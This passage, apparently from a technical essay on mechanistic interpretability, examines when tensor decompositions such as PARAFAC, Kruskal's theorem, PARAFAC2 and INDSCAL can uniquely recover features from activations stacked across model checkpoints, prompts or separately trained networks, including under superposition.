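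Uniqueness comes from the differences between models, which makes it harder to identify the features they share. The most fully shared feature would have the same weight in every model. The method can recover one such feature, since its flat profile differs from all the others, but if there are two or more, it recovers only the subspace they span. Suppose 900 of 1,000 features keep the same relative strengths in every model and each of the other 100 changes in its own way. The stack then determines the 100 but leaves 809,100 of the original 999,000 free numbers in T undetermined.

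At the other extreme, two features that exist only in model 3 also have proportional weights, such as (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 4). So if a model has several features of its own, the stack is enough to attribute them to that model but not to separate them from one another. A third mode works best for identifying features that are present in several models to different degrees.

The choice of models therefore involves a trade-off. Late checkpoints from one training run may be so alike that most features keep the same relative strengths. Models that differ more are more likely to separate the features but less likely to share Z and D.

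### System variation and object variation

Under the slice formula, a feature can change from one model to the next only by the same factor on every input. Harshman calls this system variation because we would expect it when a single influence acts on a whole system. One of Harshman's examples is an economy, with businesses as the rows of the data, measures such as production and layoffs as the columns, and months as the slices. If inflationary pressure rises one month, its effect on each business rises in proportion to how susceptible that business is.

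Object variation is the case where each row has its own version of the factor. If psychologists give people the same personality questionnaire several times, hostility may rise in one person while it falls in another. Strengths then have to be free to change from slice to slice, and the formula becomes

X_k = Z_k Dᵀ.

Now any T works again, because we can replace every Z_k with Z_kT and D with DT⁻ᵀ. The third axis constrains T no more than a longer list of inputs would.

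A language model's inputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a feature is active on French tokens in two checkpoints. If its strength on every token is 1.5 times as large in the later checkpoint, the change is system variation. If the feature is active mainly on French nouns in the earlier checkpoint and mainly on French verbs in the later one, the change is object variation, even if the feature's direction has not moved.

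A method that assumes system variation can give a wrong answer here even when it fits the data perfectly. Suppose checkpoint 1 again has activations X₁, with feature 1 active only on the first token. In checkpoint 2, feature 1 is active only on the second token, and everything else is the same. Then X₂ = [[0, 1], [1, 2]] and X₂X₁⁻¹ = [[0, 1], [1, 0]], whose eigenvalues are 1 and −1. These ratios differ, so the method's answer is unique, and it fits both checkpoints exactly.

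| Feature | Strengths in checkpoint 1 | Strengths in checkpoint 2 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True feature 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | (1, 1) |
| True feature 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | (0, 1) |
| Recovered feature A | 1 and −1 | −1 and 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Recovered feature B | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | (0.5, 1.5) |

Only feature A's direction and feature B's strengths are correct. The one clue that something is wrong is that feature A changes sign between checkpoints.

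The fit is exact because there are only two tokens. With thousands of tokens and far fewer features, a feature that moved between tokens would usually leave an error that no choice of Z and D could remove. A researcher might add components to reduce the error, perhaps one for the nouns and one for the verbs. But those components would have the same direction, so by ten Berge and Sidiropoulos's argument the data could not determine how to divide the strengths between them. Several components with nearly the same direction would still be a reason to suspect object variation.

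For such data, Harshman and Lundy recommend fitting covariances instead of the measurements. For activations, this means replacing each X_k with the neuron-by-neuron matrix X_kᵀX_k, which sums over tokens. A feature can then be active on different tokens in different checkpoints, as long as its overall strength changes differently across checkpoints from that of other features. But the correlations between features must stay roughly the same in every checkpoint, and the simplest version assumes that the features are uncorrelated. In the example with two tokens, X₁ᵀX₁ and X₂ᵀX₂ both equal [[1, 2], [2, 5]]. This analysis would therefore find no difference between the checkpoints and would leave the features undetermined, which is better than giving a unique but wrong answer.

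Real data probably contain both kinds of variation. In Harshman's example, children's abilities develop along common lines, but each child also changes in its own way. Checkpoints from a training run seem to vary in both ways too. One suggestion was to fit the common part and treat the rest as noise. Another, which Harshman had not tested, was to let strengths vary freely but penalise large changes between neighbouring occasions. This might suit checkpoints saved close together.

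Preprocessing can also destroy the proportions. Harshman and Lundy explain that correlations are unsuitable because they rescale each slice differently. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation, separately for each model, has the same effect because it gives each model a different D. Using one scale per neuron across all models, or one scale per model, is safe. Subtracting each neuron's mean over inputs within each model is also safe, and it removes constant offsets that would otherwise disrupt the proportions.

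### Three demands on a unique answer

Harshman and Lundy set three requirements for treating the factors in a unique answer as real. The answer should be well motivated, meaning that whatever produced the data could plausibly have created the condition that makes the answer unique. PCA's requirement that factors be perpendicular usually fails this test. The answer should also be testable, so that some datasets can fail, for instance when two random halves of the data give different factors. Finally, it should be univocal, meaning that the only plausible explanation of the result is that the factors are real. Harshman and Lundy also rate simple structure fairly well by these standards when researchers look for it directly, so a third mode is not the only valid basis for choosing features. Sparsity, a closely related criterion used in interpretability, may deserve similar credit.

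The case for stacking models depends on what the models are, and it is strongest when they are one network given different prompts. Harshman suggested producing system variation in psychological tests by changing the instructions or the time limit, so that a factor would become stronger or weaker for everybody. Putting different instructions before the same texts is much the same design, and because there is only one network, there is good reason to expect the feature directions to stay the same. However, an instruction may not strengthen a feature by the same factor on every text.

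The case for system variation is weaker for checkpoints. A feature's strength might be a signal minus a threshold, or zero if the difference is negative. With signals of 4 and 2 on two tokens and a threshold of 1, the strengths are 3 and 1. If training doubles both the signal and the threshold, the strengths become 6 and 2, which is system variation. If training only raises the threshold to 2, they become 2 and 0, which are not proportional to 3 and 1. Both are ordinary effects of training, so each stack needs its own check. The case is weakest for separately trained networks, because their neurons aren't matched.

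On the third demand, Harshman and Lundy argue that repeated stretching along the same directions is hard to explain except by a common influence along each direction. This is not convincing for a stack of only two models. If the activations of one are any invertible linear transformation of the activations of the other, and that transformation has real and distinct eigenvalues, the method will return its eigenvectors as features, as it did for the feature that moved between tokens. A third model provides a check because the same vectors must also be eigenvectors of X₃X₁⁻¹, and two unrelated transformations would almost never share them. Each further model that fits the same Z and D strengthens the argument.

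Even when a decomposition fits many models well, its components can be interpreted in more than one way. Harshman and Lundy note that factors that do not vary distinctly in two of the three modes merge into one. A component could therefore be a bundle of features that are always active on the same tokens and change together across models.

A component could also be an interaction between features. Harshman generated data from two factors plus a term that multiplied their contributions, then fitted the ordinary linear model and got three unique factors. In every mode, the third factor's weights were nearly proportional to the products of the other two factors' weights. Networks have many nonlinear steps, so a component for French questions might be the joint effect of a French feature and a question feature. Harshman recommends comparing the weights of different components, which would reveal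 an interaction of this simple kind.

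## Kruskal's condition and the number of features it allows

In 1977 Joseph Kruskal proved a uniqueness theorem that also covers superposition, which Harshman's eigenvector argument excludes. Its condition adds up the independence within each mode (the strengths, the directions and the weights), so a surplus in one mode can make up for a shortage in another.

### k-rank and the theorem

Kruskal's measure of independence is the k-rank, the largest k such that every set of k columns of a matrix is linearly independent. The ordinary rank is the size of the largest independent set of columns, so a single independent set is enough to make the rank high. A single dependent set is enough to make the k-rank low. For example, suppose a layer with three neurons has four features, and the first three directions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The rank is then 3 whatever the fourth direction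 is, but the k-rank varies:

| Fourth direction | Rank | Smallest dependent set | k-rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | All four directions | 3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 3 | First, second and fourth | 2 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 3 | First and fourth | 1 |

Write k_Z, k_D and k_C for the k-ranks of the strengths Z, the directions D and the weights C. Kruskal's theorem applies to any stack with two or more features. If

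k_Z + k_D + k_C ≥ 2R + 2,

then the decomposition into R features is essentially unique, meaning unique apart from the order of the features and the scaling of the vectors within each. The stack also has rank R, so no shorter list of features reproduces it.

This explains how Harshman's program could recover 10 factors from an array with 8 entries in each mode. The k-ranks could add up to as much as 24, and 10 factors require only 22. Harshman's theorem about two models is a special case. If Z and D have independent columns, then k_Z = k_D = R, and the condition reduces to k_C ≥ 2, which means that no two features have proportional weights.

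Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, are a small example of superposition, with k_D = 2. Stacking the three models from the previous section, in which the features have weights (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1), gives k_C = 3. If the strengths are linearly independent, k_Z is also 3, and the sum is 8, exactly the 2R + 2 that the theorem requires.

In model 1, an input with all three features at strength 1 still produces zero activations, just like an input with no active features, because the directions sum to zero. But the same input produces 2d₁ + 2d₂ + d₃ = −d₃ in model 2 and 2d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = d₁ in model 3. An input with no active features produces zeros in all three models, so the stacked activations distinguish the two inputs. This does not require assuming that the features are sparse.

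### Why the condition is sufficient

Kruskal's proof took 16 pages. *Kruskal's theorem* (Landsberg, 2009) restates it in geometric terms in two pages. *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (Rhodes, 2013) instead starts from the eigenvector argument.

Suppose two sets of R features reproduce the same stack. Multiplying the stack along one mode by a suitable matrix can send a feature's vector in that mode to zero, which deletes the feature from the stack because each term is a product of three vectors. Rhodes deletes some features through their strengths and others through their directions, until the remaining features have linearly independent strengths and linearly independent directions. The eigenvector argument then applies to the remaining features. Rhodes compares the results for different choices of deleted features to show that some small group of features spans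 the same space in both sets. Deleting that group leaves a smaller stack that still satisfies Kruskal's condition, so Rhodes can repeat the argument on it.

Uniqueness has a simpler proof in the case that matters most here, when the inputs are numerous and varied enough that the columns of Z are linearly independent. Each input gives a matrix of activations with one row per neuron and one column per model. This matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices d_r w_rᵀ, each multiplied by the strength of feature r on that input, where w_r lists the weights of feature r in the K models. With enough inputs, the activations determine the space spanned by these R matrices, and any other set of R features must consist of rank-one matrices from the same space. So the decomposition is unique if no linear combination of two or more of the matrices d_r w_rᵀ, with nonzero coefficients, has rank one or zero.

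When k_Z = R, Kruskal's condition becomes k_D + k_C ≥ R + 2. A proposition in Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz (2026), *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions*, shows why this is enough. Suppose k_D ≤ k_C (otherwise swap their roles), and take a mixture of m features.

- If m is at most k_C, the weights of these features are independent. The rank of the mixture then equals the number of independent directions among them, which is at least 2.
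- If m is larger than k_C, first take k_C of the features. Their mixture has rank at least k_D. Each of the others can lower the rank by at most one, and there are at most R − k_C of them, so the rank is still at least k_D + k_C − R, which is at least 2.

### What happens when the condition fails

No inequality weaker than Kruskal's guarantees uniqueness from the k-ranks alone. Lovitz and Petrov (2021), in *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, cite a result by Derksen that some stacks with k-ranks adding up to 2R + 1, one too few, do not have unique decompositions. The three directions in a plane are an example if we stack only two models. The k-ranks then add up to at most 7, and infinitely many sets of three features fit. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz prove that a stack that misses the condition by one still has rank R, so we would know how many features there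 are but not necessarily which ones.

A decomposition can fail Kruskal's condition and still be unique, but some weaker conditions are necessary. Landsberg points out that every k-rank must be at least 2, since features that are proportional in any mode can't be separated. The matrices d_r w_rᵀ must also be linearly independent. If a nontrivial linear combination of them were zero, we could add its coefficients to the feature strengths of any input without changing that input's activations in any model. Since each matrix has nK entries, R can't exceed nK. The same argument applies to the other two pairs of modes.

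When ten Berge and Sidiropoulos took up the question in 2002, attempts to prove Kruskal's condition necessary beyond rank two had failed, but nobody had found a counterexample. One is easy to build from the second row of the table above. Take the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), with independent strengths, and stack three models in which the four features have weights (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The k-ranks of Z, D and C are 4, 2 and 3. They add up to 9, and the condition requires 10. A mixture of the four features, in amounts a, b, c and e, gives the matrix

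[[a + e, e, e], [e, b + e, e], [0, 0, c]].

If e is not zero, the matrix has rank one only when a, b and c are all zero. If e is zero, the matrix is diagonal and has rank one only when exactly one of a, b and c is non-zero. The only rank-one matrices in the space are therefore those of the four features, up to scale, and the decomposition is unique.

Lovitz and Petrov's theorem covers this example because it replaces k-rank with ordinary rank. Their condition applies to every set S of two or more features. Let r_Z(S), r_D(S) and r_C(S) be the ranks of the strengths, directions and weights of the features in S. The decomposition is unique if every such set satisfies

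r_Z(S) + r_D(S) + r_C(S) ≥ 2|S| + 2,

where |S| is the number of features in it. Any stack that satisfies Kruskal's condition satisfies this one too. The difference is that a dependent set of directions now has to have enough independence in the other modes only for its own size. In the example, the first, second and fourth directions span only a plane, but their weights across the three models are independent, and that is sufficient.

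Earlier extensions of Kruskal's theorem, including those in *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of third-order tensors* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2013), use a lemma from Kruskal's proof and still need k-ranks above some threshold. Lovitz and Petrov avoid the lemma. They take two decompositions of the same tensor and combine the terms of the first with the negated terms of the second, so that the whole collection sums to zero. They prove that this collection splits into two groups that span independent spaces, which means each group must also sum to zero. Each group splits again in the same way until only pairs are left. Each pair has one term from each decomposition, and the two terms must be equal.

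The gain is large when a dictionary is mostly well spread but contains a few dependent directions. For example, Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic dictionary of 100 features in 32 dimensions has a k-rank of only 2, because 20 of the features lie in a single plane. Kruskal's condition therefore requires k_C = 100, which takes at least 100 models. Under Lovitz and Petrov's condition, 70 models are enough if the strengths are independent and the weights have as few dependencies as possible.

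Linearly dependent strengths cause a similar problem. Suppose a feature for French words is exactly as strong on every token as a feature for French nouns plus a feature for all other French words. Then k_Z is 2, and Kruskal's condition can hold only if D and C both have linearly independent columns, which excludes superposition. Under Lovitz and Petrov's condition, a single dependence of this kind requires only one extra model.

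### One extra feature per model

Suppose all the models in a stack share the same neuron axis, as checkpoints of one network do. The stack has n neurons, K models, and enough inputs for the strengths to be independent, which requires at least R inputs.

Without superposition, k_D can equal R, so two models are sufficient whatever the size of the network. With superposition, k_D is at most n because D has only n rows, and k_C is at most K. Kruskal's condition then implies

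R + n + K ≥ 2R + 2, or R ≤ n + K − 2.

Each model after the second therefore raises the limit by one feature. For a layer with 4,096 neurons and a dictionary of 131,072 features, roughly the sizes in Paulo and Belrose's study of Llama 3 8B, the stack would need 131,072 − 4,096 + 2 = 126,978 models. Lovitz and Petrov's condition doesn't change this number, since applying it to the set of all features gives the same limit.

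Arranging the models in a grid doesn't help much either. Sidiropoulos and Bro (2000) extended Kruskal's theorem to arrays with M modes, for which the k-ranks must add up to at least 2R + M − 1. If we record 10 checkpoints under each of 10 prompts and treat checkpoints and prompts as separate modes, the limit is n + 10 + 10 − 3 = n + 17 features. We can also merge the two modes into one with 100 entries, a step that Bhargava, Schulman and Sivan (2026), in *An Algorithmic Proof of Kruskal's Tensor Decomposition Theorem*, use to reduce larger arrays to three modes. If the merged weights have the highest possible k-rank, the limit rises to n + 98, which is still only n plus the number of checkpoint and prompt combinations, minus two.

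All these limits assume that the k-ranks are as high as the matrix sizes allow. This is hard to confirm for a given dictionary because verifying Kruskal's condition is NP-hard, as Bhargava and colleagues note. No known efficient method works for every large matrix.

### Uniqueness for almost all stacks

Kruskal's theorem covers every stack with given k-ranks, whereas generic uniqueness theorems ignore unusual cases. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014), in *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL*, call the decomposition generically unique for a given size and rank if the matrices Z, D and C that violate uniqueness form a set of measure zero. If we draw every entry of the three matrices from continuous distributions, the decomposition is then unique with probability one.

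Generic uniqueness holds for many more features than Kruskal's condition allows. For an array with 8 entries in each mode, as in Harshman's test, the condition allows up to 11 factors. Domanov and De Lathauwer report a computer-assisted result showing generic uniqueness for up to 23.

With ample inputs, we can estimate the generic limit by counting dimensions. The matrices with n rows and K columns form a space of dimension nK. The features' own matrices d_r w_rᵀ span an R-dimensional part of it, while the rank-one matrices form a curved set of dimension n + K − 1. Two sets in general position need not meet anywhere except at zero if their dimensions add up to at most nK. This happens when

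R ≤ nK − (n + K − 1) = (n − 1)(K − 1).

The features' matrices are rank-one members of the space they span, so they are not in general position relative to the curved set. Up to this limit, the space almost always contains no other rank-one matrices. Domanov and De Lathauwer credit Strassen (1983) with a similar result. Chiantini and Ottaviani (2011), in *On generic identifiability of 3-tensors of small rank*, proved the theorem for complex numbers with at least (n − 1)(K − 1) inputs. Domanov and De Lathauwer then extended it to real numbers, which covers activations, and reduced the minimum number of inputs to R. Their version requires at least three neurons and three models.

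For complex numbers the limit is exact, and almost every stack with more features than this has more than one decomposition. For example, three neurons and three models allow four features. With five features and enough inputs, the space the features span generally contains six rank-one matrices, and any five of them reproduce the data. This gives six equally good decompositions, and each feature is missing from one of them. The ambiguity also holds for activations, which are real numbers, because if five of the matrices are real, the sixth must be too.

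An earlier condition, which Chiantini and Ottaviani attribute to De Lathauwer, also assumes at least R inputs. It gives generic uniqueness when

R(R − 1) ≤ n(n − 1)K(K − 1)/2.

Chiantini and Ottaviani prove another bound that does not need as many inputs as features. It allows 2^(α+β−2) features, where 2^α and 2^β are the largest powers of 2 that do not exceed the two smaller dimensions of the array. For 4,096 neurons, 128 models and only 4,096 inputs, it allows 131,072 features.

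The table compares these results for 4,096 neurons and 131,072 features. The numbers are calculations from the theorems, not experimental results.

| Condition | Stacks it covers | Inputs needed | Models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruskal | All with the highest possible k-ranks | 131,072 | 126,978 |
| Chiantini and Ottaviani, powers of 2 | Almost all | 4,096 | 128 |
| De Lathauwer | Almost all | 131,072 | 46 |
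| (n − 1)(K − 1) | Almost all | 131,072 | 34 |

With 33 models, the last limit would be 131,040, only 32 features short. Each extra model raises this limit by 4,095 features instead of one. A better theorem could reduce the number of models needed only slightly, because the necessary condition R ≤ nK already requires at least 32.

Counting dimensions is not always reliable when there are fewer inputs. Chiantini and Ottaviani prove that a general 4 × 4 × 4 array with six terms has exactly two decompositions, even though comparing its 64 entries with its 60 free parameters suggests only one.

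### Why trained networks may be exceptions

Generic uniqueness can fail on a set of measure zero, and that set can still contain the cases we care about. Training doesn't draw strengths, directions and weights from independent continuous distributions, and several plausible kinds of structure would make the generic result inapplicable.

One possibility is that a feature's direction and its weights depend on the same quantity. Suppose each feature has its own number t, with direction (1, t, t², …) and weights (1, t, t², …) across the models. If the values of t are all different, D and C both have the highest possible k-rank, so checking each matrix separately would not reveal a problem. But entry (i, j) of the matrix d_r w_rᵀ is t raised to the power i + j − 2. This depends only on i + j, which takes n + K − 1 different values, so all these matrices lie in a space of dimension n + K − 1. Once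 there are that many features, their matrices span the whole space. That space also contains the matrix for every other value of t, so infinitely many decompositions fit.

In this family Kruskal's limit of n + K − 2 is the true limit. Four neurons and four models are generically enough to determine nine features, but here only six. With 4,096 neurons, 34 models would determine at most 4,128 features instead of 131,072. Real networks won't follow this formula, but it shows that a relation between directions and weights can remove almost all of the generic advantage. Training could create such a relation if, for example, common features were learned early and lay in a different part of activation space from rare ones.

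A more obvious problem with checkpoints is that many of them are near-copies. These limits depend on the rank of C, since slices whose weights are combinations of those in other slices add no information. If every weight moved in a straight line from the first checkpoint to the last, each checkpoint in between would be a weighted average of those two. C would have rank 2, and the stack could not separate more features than neurons, however many checkpoints we saved. If the weights followed combinations of three patterns over training, the generic limit would be 2 × 4,095 = 8,190 features. Thirty-four checkpoints are therefore useful only if the features change in 34 independent ways. In real data the rank would rarely drop exactly, but noise could hide patterns that differ only slightly.

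Two features may also be exactly proportional in some mode, even though this has probability zero under generic assumptions. For example, if a network represents positive and negative sentiment in opposite directions, those directions are proportional and k_D is 1. The stack then cannot separate the two features without a further assumption, such as that strengths are never negative.

Structure does not always prevent uniqueness. The example with three models and four features had many zeros in its weights and three directions in one plane, and its decomposition was still unique. A suspected pattern can also be tested on a small scale. Rhodes notes that uniqueness conditions of this kind amount to certain polynomials being non-zero. Domanov and De Lathauwer can therefore check their earlier conditions for a given size and rank on a single random example. The same reasoning applies to a restricted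 family of stacks, such as those with a fixed pattern of zeros in C. If one random member satisfies the conditions, almost all members do.

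## Stacking models whose neurons do not correspond

The limits in the previous section assume that all the models in a stack share one neuron axis, so that neuron 7 is the same neuron in every slice. Some stacks don't meet this assumption, and the theorems don't apply to them.

### Which stacks share a neuron axis

One network given different prompts has the same neurons each time. Checkpoints of one training run also match, since neuron j keeps its place in the network, although training may change what it responds to. Fine-tuned copies of one base model start from the same neurons, and there is practical evidence that these still correspond after fine-tuning. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that averaging the weights of such copies improves accuracy. That would be surprising if neuron j had a different function in each copy.

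A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, passes a running vector from layer to layer, and each layer adds to it. Entry j of this vector is the same coordinate at every depth, so the vectors from different layers can be stacked. But the hidden neurons inside one layer have no counterparts in another. Stacking the running vectors still assumes that feature directions are the same across layers. Gabriel and colleagues found that all five of the language models they studied reorganised sharply at the final layer.

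The neurons of separately trained networks don't correspond. If the networks have the same architecture, the order of their hidden neurons is arbitrary, so anyone who wants to average their weights has to reorder the neurons first. If their architectures differ, even the number of neurons may differ. Among the five models, Qwen2.5-1.5B has vectors of 1,536 entries and the others have vectors of 2,048.

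Ignoring a mismatch between neurons can produce a unique but wrong answer. The two models in the earlier example were X₁ = [[1, 2], [0, 1]] and X₂ = [[2, 2.5], [0, 0.5]]. If we record the second model's neurons in the opposite order, its matrix becomes [[2.5, 2], [0.5, 0]]. The eigenvector method still finds two distinct ratios, 2 and −0.5, and fits both matrices exactly, but one of its features has strengths 6 and 1 on the two inputs instead of the true strengths, 1 and 0.

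### How the ambiguity returns

If the neurons don't match, each model needs its own matrix of directions:

X_k = Z diag(c_k) D_kᵀ.

Nothing now separates the weights from the directions, so we can merge them into W_k = D_k diag(c_k). Placing the models side by side gives

[X₁ | X₂ | … | X_K] = Z [W₁ᵀ | W₂ᵀ | … | W_Kᵀ].

The left side is a single matrix with one row per input and one column for every neuron of every model. The equation is therefore the linear feature model from the opening section with more columns. Replacing Z with ZT and every W_k with W_kT⁻ᵀ reproduces all the activations, so T can again be any invertible matrix.

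In the example, X₂ ruled out the split that treats each input as its own feature. If the second model can have its own feature directions, that split fits again, because (2, 2.5) becomes the first feature's direction in model 2.

*An AO-ADMM approach to constraining PARAFAC2 on all modes* (2021) notes that this model is equivalent to factorising the joined matrix and is not identifiable in general. *Probabilistic PARAFAC2* (2018) compares its flexibility to that of PCA on the joined data. Crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders with one shared code and separate weights for each model, have the same form, so sparsity rather than the stacking selects their features.

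### What joining the neurons gains

Joining the neurons does help with superposition. The following argument and its numbers are derivations from the linear model, not published results.

Suppose two networks with two neurons each represent the same three features. The first network uses the earlier directions 120 degrees apart, so its activations are the same when all three features have strength 1 as when none is present. The second network uses the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so its activations are (2, 2) in the first case and (0, 0) in the second. Because its first two directions add up to the third, its activations are the same when the first two features have strength 1 as when only the third does, but the first network's activations differ between these two inputs. If we know the directions, the four neurons together determine all three strengths.

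K models with d neurons each give Kd neurons, and the joined directions can be linearly independent once Kd reaches R. With 4,096 neurons per model and 131,072 features, this takes 32 models. That is a bare minimum, since a square matrix usually amplifies noise badly.

It also assumes that the models have no features of their own. Suppose each model has S shared features and P private ones. The total is then S + KP, so we need

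K ≥ S/(d − P),

and no number of models is enough if P is as large as d. With 131,072 features per model, a private share of 1% raises the requirement from 32 models to 47, and 2% raises it to 88. At about 3%, which is 4,096 features, each new model brings as many new features as new neurons, and joining them never catches up.

Even in the best case, joining the neurons gives only the space spanned by the columns of Z, so another method has to find T. ICA is one candidate, because the joined matrix could have as many neurons as features, while a single model in superposition has fewer.

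### Similarity matrices and constant angles

Another approach removes the neurons from the data. For each model, compute the matrix S_k = X_kX_kᵀ, whose entry (i, j) is the inner product of the activations on inputs i and j. Reordering or rotating a model's neurons leaves S_k unchanged, and models of different widths give matrices of the same size. In terms of features,

S_k = Z diag(c_k) Φ_k diag(c_k) Zᵀ, where Φ_k = D_kᵀD_k

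holds the inner products between the feature directions of model k.

This is not enough to determine Z if Φ_k can be any matrix. Harshman and Lundy cite a 1964 result by Meredith that covers this case. For any invertible T, we can replace Z with ZT and absorb the inverse into the matrices Φ_k without changing any S_k. We therefore need to restrict Φ_k in some way instead of assuming a common D.

INDSCAL, the method that Carroll and Chang developed for similarity judgements, has the strictest constraint. It sets every Φ_k to the identity matrix, so that S_k = Z diag(c_k²) Zᵀ. This is a CP decomposition with Z in two of its modes, so the earlier uniqueness results apply. But feature directions must then be perpendicular in every model, which is impossible under superposition. Even without superposition, INDSCAL can return the wrong strengths. In the example, where the true directions are 45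 degrees apart, it fits the two similarity matrices exactly but returns strengths in the proportions 10.1 to 1 and 1.9 to 1, instead of (1, 0) and (1, 1).

PARAFAC2, another of Harshman's models, requires only that Φ_k be the same matrix Φ in every model. Two features can lie at any angle to each other, as long as that angle is the same in every model. This is equivalent to writing D_k = P_kF, where F is common to all models and P_k has orthonormal columns. The models then differ only by a rotation and by how strongly they weight each feature.

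Researchers use PARAFAC2 when one mode of the data isn't comparable across slices. *Knowledge-Guided Pattern Discovery via Coupled Tensor Factorizations* (Johannessen, van der Ploeg and Acar, 2026) analyses blood measurements from 133 men after a meal. PARAFAC2 let each man have his own time course for each component, whereas CP would have imposed the same one on everybody. Other researchers have used PARAFAC2 to detect backdoors in neural networks.

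PARAFAC2 leaves one extra ambiguity. *tPARAFAC2* (2024) explains that a component's weight in any one slice can change sign if its vector in that slice does too. A feature's direction in model 3 could therefore be reversed relative to its direction in model 2, unless we require positive weights.

*SPARTan* (2017) cites a result that four slices, here four models, are enough for a unique decomposition. With ten features, the similarity matrices of three models contain 165 independent numbers, and the decomposition has 165 unknowns after allowing for rescaling. Four models give 220 numbers for 175 unknowns. Such counts are only suggestive, but they are consistent with a threshold of four models.

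It is unrealistic to expect Φ_k to be exactly constant. Harshman and Lundy say that approximate stability is enough in practice, but that too much variation leads to unstable or degenerate solutions. They also conjecture that Φ_k could vary in restricted ways and the solution would still be unique.

### Matching the neurons but not the inputs

Xu, Parkkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures*, study the reverse problem, where the neurons match and the inputs do not. For a network, this would mean running one model on several collections of text that have no texts in common. Their model assumes that every collection has the same feature directions D and the same covariance matrix G between feature strengths. Only the weights differ. The covariance matrix of the neurons in collection k is then

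Cov_k = D diag(c_k) G diag(c_k) Dᵀ.

Harshman and Lundy had already given this formula in 1994 as the model behind PARAFAC2. It is also the formula for S_k above, with D in place of Z and G in place of Φ. In the simplest version, the features are uncorrelated and G is diagonal, but Xu and colleagues allow any correlations that are the same in every collection.

R features are provably identifiable, up to order and scale, from C(R + 3, 4) collections with sufficiently varied weights. That is 715 collections for ten features and about 42 billion for a thousand.

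The number can be derived from a polynomial, though the published proof may proceed differently. If another set of features also fits, the correlation between any two features in that set must be the same in every collection. Their variances and covariance are quadratic in the R true weights, so requiring a constant correlation gives an equation of degree four in those weights, with C(R + 3, 4) coefficients. If the equation holds in that many sufficiently varied collections, every coefficient is zero and the equation holds for all possible weights. As all the weights except one shrink to zero, any two alternative features that both contain the remaining true feature become perfectly correlated, which contradicts a constant correlation below one. So each true feature appears in only one alternative feature, and the two sets are the same.

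This covers the worst case, and Xu and colleagues stress that far fewer datasets usually suffice. In simulations with ten correlated components and 10 to 30 datasets of 5,000 samples each, the average correlation between the components their method recovered and the true ones was at least 0.99. With 20 datasets, the average correlation was 0.82 for a method that assumes uncorrelated components and 0.48 for CP fitted to the covariances. When the components were independent, these simpler methods did as well as the new one, or nearly as well. With only 200 samples per dataset, the new method's average correlation fell to 0.90.

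Xu and colleagues also applied the method to resting-state brain scans of 565 people, treating each person as a dataset and extracting five components. Two of these had a correlation of 0.96. The researchers suggest that several correlated components may form a larger network that the other methods missed. But the method could also have split one component in two, and there were no known components to check against. Refitting to resampled data gave components that correlated 0.88 on average with the originals.

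A constant G is a strong assumption for language models, because recipes and legal contracts, for example, differ in which features occur together as well as in how strong each feature is. The theorem also requires linearly independent directions, so it does not apply to features in superposition.

### What superposition does to constant angles

PARAFAC2 seems to have the same limitation. *Early soft and flexible fusion of EEG and fMRI via tensor decompositions* (2020) gives the usual form of the model, in which P_k has R perpendicular columns. This is impossible for a layer with fewer than R neurons.

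But this limit comes from how the model is written, not from the requirement that Φ be constant. If every model is a rotated copy of one set of overlapping directions, the inner products between those directions are the same in every model, however many features there are. The polynomial argument also still works for matched inputs, with Z in place of D, and the columns of Z can be independent whenever there are enough inputs. The directions don't have to be independent, as long as no two are proportional. By this derivation, constant inner products identify features even under superposition, given enough models. The worst-case number of models is impractically large, but a count of equations and unknowns for 4,096 neurons and 131,072 features suggests that 34 might be enough.

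The inner products can't be exactly constant across real networks of different widths if features outnumber neurons and each network uses all its dimensions. For example, Φ_k would have rank 1,536 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2,048 in Pythia-1.4B, so the two matrices could not be equal.

There is some evidence that the cosines between features are roughly constant across models. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, measured interference as the cosine between the directions of two sparse autoencoder features. They compared the small language models Pythia-70M and GPT-2 and found many pairs of features with unrelated meanings that interfere in both. In larger models, they found signs of the same interference for some types of feature but no clear effect for several others. The pattern of overlaps is therefore not random, but PARAFAC2 requires all the cosines to be nearly equal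 across models, not just some of the large ones. The comparison also depends on matching features across models by their written descriptions, and on sparse autoencoders, whose features vary between runs.

Joining neurons across models does not remove interference that the models share. If all features have equal weights, the cosine between two features in the joined space is the average of their cosines in the separate models. Unrelated overlaps therefore average toward zero, so a typical cosine of 0.016 between random directions in 4,096 dimensions falls to about 0.003 over 32 models. But two features with a cosine of 0.4 in every model still have a cosine of 0.4 after joining. The regularity that supports PARAFAC2 thus limits how much superposition joining can undo.

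### Why alignment finds a space but not its axes

Most recent work on comparing many models uses neither method. It aligns the models instead, by finding a transformation of each model's activations that brings them all close together. In generalised Procrustes analysis, the transformations Q_k are rotations (reflections are allowed), and the method minimises

Σ_k ‖X_kQ_k − U‖²

where U is the average of the rotated matrices. Now rotate everything once more by the same matrix Q, replacing each Q_k with Q_kQ and U with UQ. Every distance stays the same, so the sum does too. The method determines how the models are turned relative to one another but says nothing about which axes of the common space are features.

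Generalised canonical correlation analysis allows transformations that also stretch. *Multi-way Representation Alignment* (Achara, Gaintseva et al., 2026) formulates it as minimising the sum of the differences between all pairs of transformed models. Here too, rotating all the transformed models in the same way changes neither the sum nor its constraint. Standard software returns specific axes, usually eigenvectors ordered by agreement between models, but as with PCA, those axes come from a convention that the data do not test.

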